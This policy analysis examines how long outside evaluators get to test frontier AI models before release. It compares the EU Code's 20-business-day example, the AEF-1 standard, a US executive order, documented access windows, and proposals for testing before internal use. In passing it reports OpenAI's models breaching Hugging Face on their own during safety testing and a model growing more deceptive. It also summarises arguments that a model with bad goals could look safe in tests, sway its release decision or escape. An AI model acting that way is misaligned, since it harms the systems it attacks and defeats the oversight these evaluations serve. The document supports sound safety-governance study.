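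Appendix 3.4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires developers to give their evaluation teams time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. How much time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", but the Code doesn't identify the exceptions.

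The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives 20 business days as an example, so Charnock and colleagues slightly overstate it when they write in one place that the Code requires at least that long for most evaluations. A developer could allow ten days and argue that a familiar test needed no more. The argument would have to be about the test rather than a launch date, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

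The example applies to both the developer's own staff and outsiders. Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that conduct the evaluations, and Appendix 3.5 requires developers to give independent external evaluators adequate time on the same terms. The requirement for outsiders matters because they have to wait for access, while staff can often start during training. A company that tested a model internally for two months and gave an outside group four days could not use the internal testing to make up for the short external test.

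The Code doesn't set a start date for the 20 days. Since the time covers designing tests as well as running them, a developer could begin counting before the testers have any version of the model. The glossary defines "model" to include the most advanced versions and those that people use widely, so testing only an early checkpoint is probably not enough. But the appendix doesn't require developers to give testers the final version for all 20 days. Under one of its opening principles, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. That favours starting the count when testers can first use the model, though a company could reasonably disagree.

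The same appendix also requires that testers get enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower a model's scores. A developer that gave an evaluator 20 business days but set a tight rate limit could match the number of days in the example and still not provide enough computing power.

### What can shorten the period

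A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, though it may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase it.

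This is close to the argument for shorter tests of small updates, but stricter in one way. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, although its time horizon was longer than GPT-5's. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to show, separately for biology, cyber attacks, loss of control and manipulation, that this gain was minor and made no material difference to the risk. METR's test covered only some of these areas.

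A reference model released since the Code came out must have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, must have received the report on it. Older models are exempt from both requirements. This is a weakness, since a developer could compare a new model with one from early 2025 that outsiders had tested for only a week. The exemption helps developers less each year, because few new frontier models score as low as the older ones did.

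Charnock and colleagues assign at least 20 business days even to the lowest level of outside access, which they consider suitable for minor updates. That is more demanding than the Code, which lets a developer skip outside evaluators for some updates. They also match this level to "best practice", which the Code's glossary defines as what developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. But the same paper reports windows of about one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so although 20 days may be good practice, it was not common when they wrote.

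A second exemption covers developers that can't find a qualified outside evaluator. They must have started looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators they identified. This period is for recruiting evaluators, whereas the 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 are for testing. A developer that uses the exemption has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption would be hard to use if an evaluator had declined because the developer offered too few days for testing.

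Developers also don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. During training they can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, which don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. The full assessment must come before the model goes on the European market. If a developer later deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its case for safety, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version. This rule should cover significant updates that keep the same name, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

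### What the AI Office learns

System cards often omit testing times, but the AI Office should receive them. The developer must send it a confidential report on each model, describing the access and other resources it gave to its own teams and to outside evaluators. For the outside evaluators, the developer can instead arrange for them to send the information about their own work directly to the AI Office. The office could then learn how many days an evaluator had, even if the evaluator's contract lets the developer approve what it publishes.

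The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may not learn how long the model was tested until launch day. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. In that interim report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it can leave out the section on testers' access and resources. The AI Office might therefore not learn how long outside evaluators had with the model until about three weeks after launch.

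The public may learn less, because developers publish a summary of the report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to give a number of days.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking the Act, whereas the 20 days for testers is an example in a voluntary code. To penalise a developer that gave testers less time, the Commission would have to show that the developer's testing fell short of its legal duty. A company that never signed the code has the same duty but can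 meet it in another way.

A company's lawyers could easily dispute what "most" and "appropriate" mean. The Commission would also need people who can judge whether a particular biology test could be done properly in a week. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter argued in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, and that the Commission should recruit technical specialists much as UK AISI does. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But the law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the rule, its staff could spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

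### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, launched in San Diego. The event page, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, announced a new standard for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites that standard, AEF-1, as version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and its full title describes "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

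SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra uses AEF-1's phrase "often necessary", which is a little weaker than the Code's "appropriate" for "most" cases. Neither document is good evidence for the other's number. AEF-1 came out five months after the Code, so the evaluators may have adopted a figure that developers had already agreed to.

Besides time, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the particular features under test, according to Charnock and colleagues. It also recommends giving them relevant information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), details of the training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. Evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users will be able to. One of the paper's five authors, Aidan Homewood, also co-wrote AEF-1, so the paper's use of the standard is not an entirely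 independent endorsement.

AEF-1 is voluntary. Evaluators helped write it and benefit from longer access, but they also know best how long their work takes. Its main practical use is to give evaluators a published minimum to compare their access with, so one that got four days can cite that minimum instead of only saying it was rushed. The comparison has no legal effect, and the evaluator must be free to publish its dates.

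*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to twelve evaluation projects, including joint testing exercises, and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly because it was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems. Contract terms were not public, so the researchers had to judge access and independence from other signs. Outsiders trying to check whether a company had kept to 20 days would face the same problem.

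### Executive Order 14409

The US order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners. Any weeks between that release and a wider launch don't count towards the 30 days. Thirty days contain between 20 and 22 weekdays, so the longest period under the US order is about as long as the shortest in the European example.

A limit of this kind mainly protects developers from delay. It doesn't assure testers of enough time, since one day of access would satisfy "up to 30 days". It could even work against them, because an institute that noticed something alarming on day 28 and needed weeks to follow it up, as UK AISI did with Astra, would need the developer to agree to wait.

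A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and the final order cut that maximum by two-thirds. Sources differ on whether the draft would have made access mandatory. If it did, the government also gave up the power to require any access, which is a much larger concession. Ninety days would have been about three times the longest documented access window, and long enough for some of the human studies that take longer than any current window allows.

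CBS News reported on 10 September 2026 that the framework for carrying out the order had been finalised in August but not published. The public therefore can't check how the government divides the time between testers, or what happens if testers find something alarming on the last day. The order has already been applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both of which predate the final framework. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 24 days after the order, so any access that began under the order was shorter than the maximum.

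People disagree about whether the order works as a licensing system, in which a company may not release a model until the government agrees. Formally it is not one, because access under the order is voluntary. But a company might still find it hard to refuse, because the government has other ways to delay a model. In June, for example, it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If companies take part mainly because they fear such measures, the arrangement has some of the force of a licence without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

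### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53 requires developers to report on their testing but does not set how long that testing must last. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Its best-known time limit gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it. If Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model closely, it too leaves the length of testing to the developer.

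The EU Code also sets firmer time limits for reporting incidents than for testing. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that involves their model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines apply except in exceptional circumstances, whereas the Code gives a testing time only as an example. Incident deadlines are easier to write because the same limit can suit every model. The time a test needs varies with the model and the method, but a minimum that allows exceptions would be better than no minimum.

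The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its step on outside evaluators sets no minimum testing time, so a company could carry it out by giving an evaluator an afternoon or a month.

### The documented windows against 20 days

Most published testing times are much shorter than the European figure. The table converts them to business days. For access windows, it counts weekdays from first access to the day before release, including public holidays. Where no full window is available, it gives the time the tester worked or had access.

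| Model | Tester | Business days | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 11 | Access window |
| o1-preview | METR | 7 | Access window |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 5 | Access window |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Probably 15 | Testing |
| GPT-5 | METR | 20 | Access window |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 5 | Access window |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 11 | Access window |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Probably 6 | Testing |
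| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 8 | Access window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | About 5 per test | Testing |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 6 | Assessment period |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 | Access given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 | Testing |

The median is six business days, less than a third of 20, but it is only a rough guide because the rows measure different things. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues likewise found no sign that any frontier developer had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

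Only METR's work on GPT-5 reaches the 20-day figure. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, coincidentally the day the Commission released the Code, and shared its preliminary results after 16 business days. If the 20 days are only for designing, running and analysing tests, METR's work may also have fallen slightly short.

A low number in the table is not necessarily a breach. The tests in the first four rows predate the Code, and those of GPT-5 through GPT-5.5 took place before the Commission could enforce the law. Some of the later models might also qualify for an exemption for particular risks.

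The short testing time for GPT-6 Astra is harder to excuse. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, a month after the Commission's powers began. Its virology score was the highest SecureBio had seen, so it is difficult to treat Astra as no more dangerous in biology than an earlier model. OpenAI could argue that SecureBio already had its tests and needed less time, but SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. A better defence would be that another qualified evaluator had longer with the model, which the AI Office could check in OpenAI's confidential report. OpenAI would need no defence under the American order, because every period in the table fits within 30 days.

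## Proposals for a minimum testing period

The European Code gives 20 business days only as an example, and the American order sets 30 days as an upper limit, so neither guarantees testers a minimum amount of time. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, proposed a guaranteed "minimum testing period" for frontier AI on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. He summarized his argument in the post's subtitle: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind."

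### The argument for a common minimum

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Testers find more problems when they have more time.
2. A developer that waits alone loses customers, and part of its lead, to rivals that don't wait.
3. If every developer has to wait equally long, none of them loses ground to the others by waiting.
4. Governments, or the developers together, should therefore set a minimum.

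There is fairly good evidence that longer testing finds more when a model's abilities take effort to bring out. In one case, two weeks of work on a model's tools raised its cyber score by nearly 10 points. But lawmakers can't determine from this evidence how many days of testing to require.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses a mathematical model to calculate what a company loses by waiting to release when its rival does not. Two companies each develop an AI model and choose a time *t* to release it. Quality *q*(*t*) rises with development time, but more and more slowly, and the harm to society falls as quality rises. The company that releases first gets a market share α of more than half, and its rival gets 1 − α. If they release together, they split the market equally. A company's profit is e^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*))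 × its share, where *r* is the rate at which later profits lose value and *v* is what the AI model is worth to customers.

If both companies plan to release on the same day, either can raise its share from a half to α by releasing slightly earlier. The same is true of the new date, so the release date keeps moving earlier until releasing first earns no more than following later with a better product. In Qi's worked example, α is 0.7 and both companies release at time 0.38 (the units are arbitrary). A company without a rival would wait until 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. By the paper's formula, each company would earn about 2.3 times as much if both waited until 2.40, but a company that waited alone would lose the larger share to its rival. About nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from rivalry, and the rest comes from the companies' indifference to harm.

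These proportions depend on numbers Qi chose for illustration, but the pressure is real. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Companies sometimes wait alone, as Anthropic did with Mythos that spring, but Amodei thinks it lost much of its lead by waiting.

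Amodei has long hoped that good practices would spread without a rule. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Two weeks after his first post, Adler published *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, which called for minimum safety practices instead. Adler has the better case on testing time, because recruits can reward a company only for practices they can see, and companies rarely publish how long outsiders had to test a model.

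An equal wait would also preserve the order in which companies launch. If one company finishes three weeks before another and both must wait four weeks, the first still launches three weeks earlier. That should make the rule easier for the leading company to accept.

But the four steps justify a common rule, which doesn't have to be a minimum number of days. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also says that developers have a coordination problem rather than too little goodwill. It proposes outside standards, independent audits and the power to block a release that fails them. Every developer would face the same tests, however long they took.

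### What Hassabis and Amodei propose

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published plans for testing models before release. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates Wall Street under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the body's funding. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write some tests itself and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

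At first, developers would voluntarily hand over models "up to 30 days before release". Like the limit in the executive order issued six weeks earlier, this is a maximum and doesn't guarantee any minimum testing time. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before entering the US market. Hassabis doesn't specify a minimum testing time or a deadline for the decision at this later stage. He says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, which is the closest he comes to proposing a shared waiting period.

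Amodei wrote in a June essay that frontier models should have to go through technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short (Turan, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests.

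Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, summarises the rules Anthropic wants. They would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The developer would have to test for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

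Anthropic's summary doesn't specify a number of days or how early the evaluator must get the model. The omission matters because reviewing a developer's test results takes much less time than running new tests. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve later ones, but this doesn't guarantee anyone time before a public release.

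An outside authority must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, and Amodei wants an outside authority to have both powers over frontier AI. But aviation authorities check a settled design against requirements published in advance, and frontier AI has few such requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this gap in a rival plan by OpenAI, which explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure a model's risks. Aviation authorities also don't approve a design because a set number of days has passed, so the comparison with aircraft supports required tests rather than a minimum testing period.

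Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) draws its comparison from drug approval instead. It argues that AI companies should keep developing models but slow their release, just as laboratories keep inventing compounds that patients can't buy until they pass safety tests. The comparison is flawed because an experimental drug does nothing while it sits in the laboratory, but an AI model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. For this reason METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends testing earlier instead of testing more before release.

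### When the clock starts

A minimum testing period could pass while a tight rate limit kept testers idle. To prevent this, the requirement could count only the days on which testers had working access and enough computing power. The developer's records of their requests would show which days qualified.

A developer could also start the testing period with an early checkpoint and then release a very different version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal about waits before internal use, lists three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the company deploys. annawang would start the period when the developer files a hash of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it changes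 if the weights change at all. An auditor could use it to check that customers get the version the testers had, without holding a copy of the model.

Starting the testing period only when the final version is ready creates a different problem. In Qi's model, a company must declare its AI model finished, stop improving it, and then wait for a period Δ. Companies race to declare first, so they declare at *t** − Δ, where *t** is when they would have released without the rule. The product still comes out at *t**, but with less development. If Δ is half of *t**, the numbers in Qi's example imply that quality (*q*) falls from about 0.32 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Harm, which Qi sets at (1 − *q*)², rises from about 0.46 to 0.68. If the company can keep improving the AI model while it waits, release moves to *t** + Δ and quality rises to about 0.44.

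Qi concludes that a mandatory delay during which the model is frozen always does harm, whereas a minimum quality standard can produce the best result for society. But Qi assumes that a better model is safer and that a perfect model does no harm, which is doubtful for skill in biology or hacking. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks but also more deceptive. Qi's basic analysis also leaves out anything testers might learn during the delay, though Qi accepts that a delay could be worthwhile if it screened out bad models. The paper makes a good case against a delay without testing, but its case against a delay used for testing is much weaker.

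A minimum testing period creates a dilemma if testers find a serious fault on, say, day 15 and the developer retrains the model to remove it. Restarting the period would give the developer a reason to argue that the fault is harmless, but letting it continue could give customers a change that hardly anyone has tested. A sensible rule would require repeating only the tests that the fix could affect, plus a quick comparison of the two versions, like Anthropic's comparison of UK AISI's snapshot of Opus 4.5 with the final model. Someone other than the developer would have to choose which tests to repeat.

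### Small updates and urgent fixes

A four-week minimum testing period would need an exception for security patches. annawang would let the auditor approve the early use of one named checkpoint in response to a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the approval. This could also work for releases if the exception covered only the fix and the company couldn't add new abilities to it.

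For ordinary updates, the wait annawang proposes applies once a model is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. This comparison matters because small gains add up. Suppose a rule covers any gain of at least five points on a general index, and a developer releases three updates that each gain two points. None would trigger a wait if the regulator compared each update with the one before, but the third would if the regulator compared it with the last model that completed a wait, because it is six points ahead of that model. Under annawang's plan, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

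However, a capability threshold misses changes in behaviour, so even exempt updates would need their behaviour and safeguards checked. These checks are among the easier ones to prepare in advance, and a few days might be enough for a minor update.

Some future models may never have a final version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that agents that keep learning during use could change so much that the original tests no longer apply. A longer wait before release wouldn't help much with such a model. Regulators would have to require new tests at intervals, or after a certain amount of further learning.

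### Rivals abroad and the cost to users

A shared minimum testing period keeps the companies it covers from losing ground to each other while they test, but they can still lose ground to companies it doesn't cover. Hassabis wants his rules to apply to every frontier model, regardless of where it was developed or whether its weights are public. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* objects that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to submit their models. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI rather than from technical barriers, so he is unlikely to submit Zhipu's models voluntarily.

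To the extent that Hassabis explains how a minimum testing period would be enforced, he relies on access to the American market. This could work for a company that wants to sell a service to American customers. It would be much less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download from a server abroad. The government could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, but it could not stop every private user from running one. Yet open-weight models most need testing before release, because nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards.

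How much the covered companies would lose depends on their lead. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another LessWrong post, cites public evidence that the leading Chinese models are several months behind the American ones on average. A four-week testing period would use up part of that lead only once, because a developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one. Every launch would come four weeks later, but the gap between launches would stay the same. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, and that Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He would tighten export controls on chips to protect the American lead, then use some of that lead to develop models more carefully.

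Users also lose out when a useful model is delayed by a month, most clearly in computer security. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. If defenders have to wait for a model like that, the flaws stay open longer, and an attacker with another model may find them first. A staged release addresses much of this objection, because selected defenders can use the model while testing continues. Qi also finds that a narrow first release is more valuable when the possible harm is uncertain, because the company learns from it, but that competition shortens this stage. A law would need to state whether its minimum testing period ends when the first defenders get the model or when everyone does. Otherwise, a company could release the model to much of the public before the period ends by calling them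 "selected users".

### Who controls the gate

A government with the power to delay a model's release may use it for bad reasons or without giving a reason. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two cases from the summer of 2026. An export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout. The government did not publish its criteria or how it chose which organisations could have access. Fortune (2026) also found few rules and little transparency in these decisions.

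Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser, argues that even the administration didn't know which safety standards would satisfy it. The essay predicted that the administration would answer "no" to every request for a general release until it had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, as Anthropic's models came back and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a government review that Sam Altman called "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The essay's complaint about secrecy has held up better, since neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place.

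De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and asks for published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone to hold accountable. For decades, the US government has published the encryption strength or computer performance at which its export controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could publish a threshold for AI models in the same way and still keep its cyber tests classified.

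A fixed testing period is harder to abuse than an open-ended approval because it ends on a known date. An official with a grudge can delay an approval indefinitely, but can't extend a 20-day period to 60 days without visibly breaking the rule. The drawback is that a model could fail every test and still launch on day 21. Lawmakers could address this by allowing the release when the period ends unless the agency publishes a finding against it. The developer could challenge that finding in court. Anthropic says its framework includes safeguards against misuse of the power to block releases, but its summary doesn't describe them.

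If the industry ran the minimum testing period itself, the arrangement could raise concerns about collusion, since rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests reserving the extra time for outside red teaming, external review and published summaries of each model's risks. That would give the delay a visible public purpose, but the companies would probably still want a law permitting the agreement.

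### Three designs for one launch

The design of the rule matters a great deal. In an invented example, a developer called Lumen finishes a model, L2, gives outside evaluators full access the same day, and hopes to launch in two weeks. L2 scores eight points higher on a general index than L1, the last model that evaluators tested in full, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Three teams of evaluators work at the same time. Automated tests of biology and cyber skills take 4 business days, and attacks on the safeguards take 10. Sabotage tests take 26 because L2 recognises the old scenarios and the team has to write new ones. A few months later, Lumen finishes L2.1, a small update that scores one point higher than L2. By then all the tests exist, and the slowest, the attacks on the safeguards, again take 10 business days.

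The table compares a fixed period of 20 business days, a list of the three tests, and a period of 5 business days plus 2 for every point of ability gained over the last fully tested model.

| Design | Earliest launch of L2 | Earliest launch of L2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of days | After 20 business days, with the sabotage tests unfinished | After 20 business days, 10 of them after the last test has ended |
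| List of tests | After 26 business days | After 10 business days |
| Period that grows with the gain | After 21 business days, with the sabotage tests unfinished | After 7 business days, with the attacks on the safeguards unfinished |

The list does best here because the wait is only as long as the tests take. But Lumen would have a strong interest in a shorter list, since L2 could launch after 10 business days without the sabotage tests. Evaluators could rush an item if the rule required only that they complete it, so each item would need a minimum effort, such as a number of runs or hours of expert work. A list also leaves no time to follow up unexpected results, as UK AISI needed to do with Astra. Under the fixed period, evaluators could use the ten spare days with L2.1 for this.

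The growing period depends on a score that nobody can measure precisely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, has an uncertainty range of almost five points, which would amount to nearly ten business days under this rule. Lumen could also shorten the wait by measuring L2 with a small token budget, which would make it look less capable than it is. A simpler rule would have only two classes of model, so evaluators and developers would only have to agree on which class a model belongs to. AEF-1 already does something similar by tying its 20 business days to "substantially novel systems", as quoted by miclchen.

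The minimum period can also grow with each release, however much the model has improved. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes adding two weeks at a time until the interval reaches an agreed ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. This would give developers time to adjust. But Lumen would have to wait two weeks longer to release L2.1 than it did for L2, even though there was less to test, and it might respond by combining its improvements into fewer, larger releases.

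Lawmakers could combine the list with a minimum of 20 business days for new generations and 5 for updates. L2 would then launch after 26 business days and L2.1 after 10, the same as under the list alone. The minimum would make a difference if Lumen had persuaded the regulator to drop the sabotage tests. L2 would then wait 20 business days instead of 10, and the evaluators could use the extra 10 days to look for what the list had left out.

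## Testing before internal use and after release

The three possible rules for Lumen would all delay the launch of L2, but Lumen's staff could use the model for their own work from the day they finished it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," according to Axios. He expects a smart model with bad goals to do damage before release, during training or in its developer's own tests.

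### Harm before release

An agent can do harm as soon as its developer gives it tools to run programs and send requests over a network, while a chatbot that only writes text can do little harm until somebody acts on what it writes.

The clearest example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out on their own during safety testing. A longer wait before release would not have prevented it, because it did not involve customers. But since the breach happened during a test, a company that tests earlier also takes this risk earlier. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

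METR, which recommended earlier testing in January 2025, also wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it. A forecast can't replace a test, but it is the only one of these checks that a company can use to work out how much security it needs before it has a model that could be stolen.

Hobbhahn's claim is too broad if it includes misuse. An outsider who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't use a model until the developer releases it, so the developer can still test refusals and filters shortly before release. Hobbhahn's argument is much stronger for theft and for models that act against their developer's wishes.

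*Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying only the public release could make things worse. If a company uses a model with bad goals to build its successor, the successor may have bad goals too, and may be clever enough to look safe in tests, influence the decision to release it, or escape. Testers who first see it shortly before launch would then be too late. The delay also leaves outsiders studying older models, so they are less prepared for newer ones. The post accepts that holding back the first seriously dangerous models would probably reduce misuse in the short term, and calls its recommendation tentative.

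The argument depends on an AI model that can do most of the research on its own successor. METR's recent study of Anthropic found that AI mostly assists the company's researchers, but it also found some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. The case for testing before internal use is therefore partly about models that don't exist yet, though the Hugging Face breach shows that current models can already do some harm.

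### How long companies use models before launch

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The AI Futures Project dates the first internal deployment of Mythos to 24 February 2026 and notes that the public still didn't have it four months later. A few outside partners got the model long before the public did, so both figures can be right.

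METR's study also covers three newer models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026 respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* All three were still unreleased when METR published the study on 5 November, at least three months after Model 2 finished training.

Judging from a chart in METR's report, which Brinton discusses in *If it's not safe for the public*, most employees could use Model 4 by late September. If training ended no earlier than September, the company had at most about four weeks to test the finished model before most of its staff could use it, and possibly no time at all. Brinton estimates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's own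 version of Epoch AI's index. If the two indexes have about the same scale, that lead is roughly four months of progress at the industry's recent rate of 14 points a year.

Outside review of internal use can come very late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's August 2026 report and assesses the models the company had on 15 July. The review appeared 113 days after that date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a disagreement is most useful before staff start relying on a model, when the company can still act on it with less disruption.

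Maheshwari and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both bear on internal use. But a developer's transparency report under SB 53 and its full assessment under the EU Code are due only when a model reaches the market. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports this proposal but expects disputed judgment calls, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

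### A wait before internal use

annawang's proposal of November 2026 would put a fixed wait before internal use. A legislature would set a number of calendar days, 10 at first and possibly 90 later. The developer would save checkpoints throughout training and file the hash of each one with an auditor. Until the wait was over, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

Developers could also keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against freezing training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints, and because better training methods would accumulate during the freeze and could cause a larger jump in capability afterwards. The wait might have to get longer because some faults take more time to appear, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together or when a model has a lasting memory.

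Once any checkpoint is capable enough to trigger a wait, the rule covers every model in its family, including versions that have just finished pre-training. Models below a fixed capability level are exempt, and the auditor can clear a single checkpoint early in an emergency.

Suppose Lumen files a checkpoint on 1 March under a ten-day rule. Staff can use it for research from 11 March. If Lumen trains it further and files the new version on 5 March, that version has a different hash and must wait until 15 March. If Lumen files a version every day, then from 11 March its staff always have one that is ten days old and never have to stop work. But the testers can't examine each daily version thoroughly.

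The first version of this rule would give testers ten calendar days, which include six to eight weekdays. That is little more than the median of six business days in the documented outside tests, but the advantage is that testing would take place before staff rely on the model.

Under annawang's rule, developers could start safety testing on the first day. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, so the rule would need standards for isolating the model. A hash identifies a version but doesn't show whether anyone used it, so the auditor would need records of its use. A developer could also escape the rule by making a checkpoint look less capable than it is, and Lumen could shorten its wait in a similar way.

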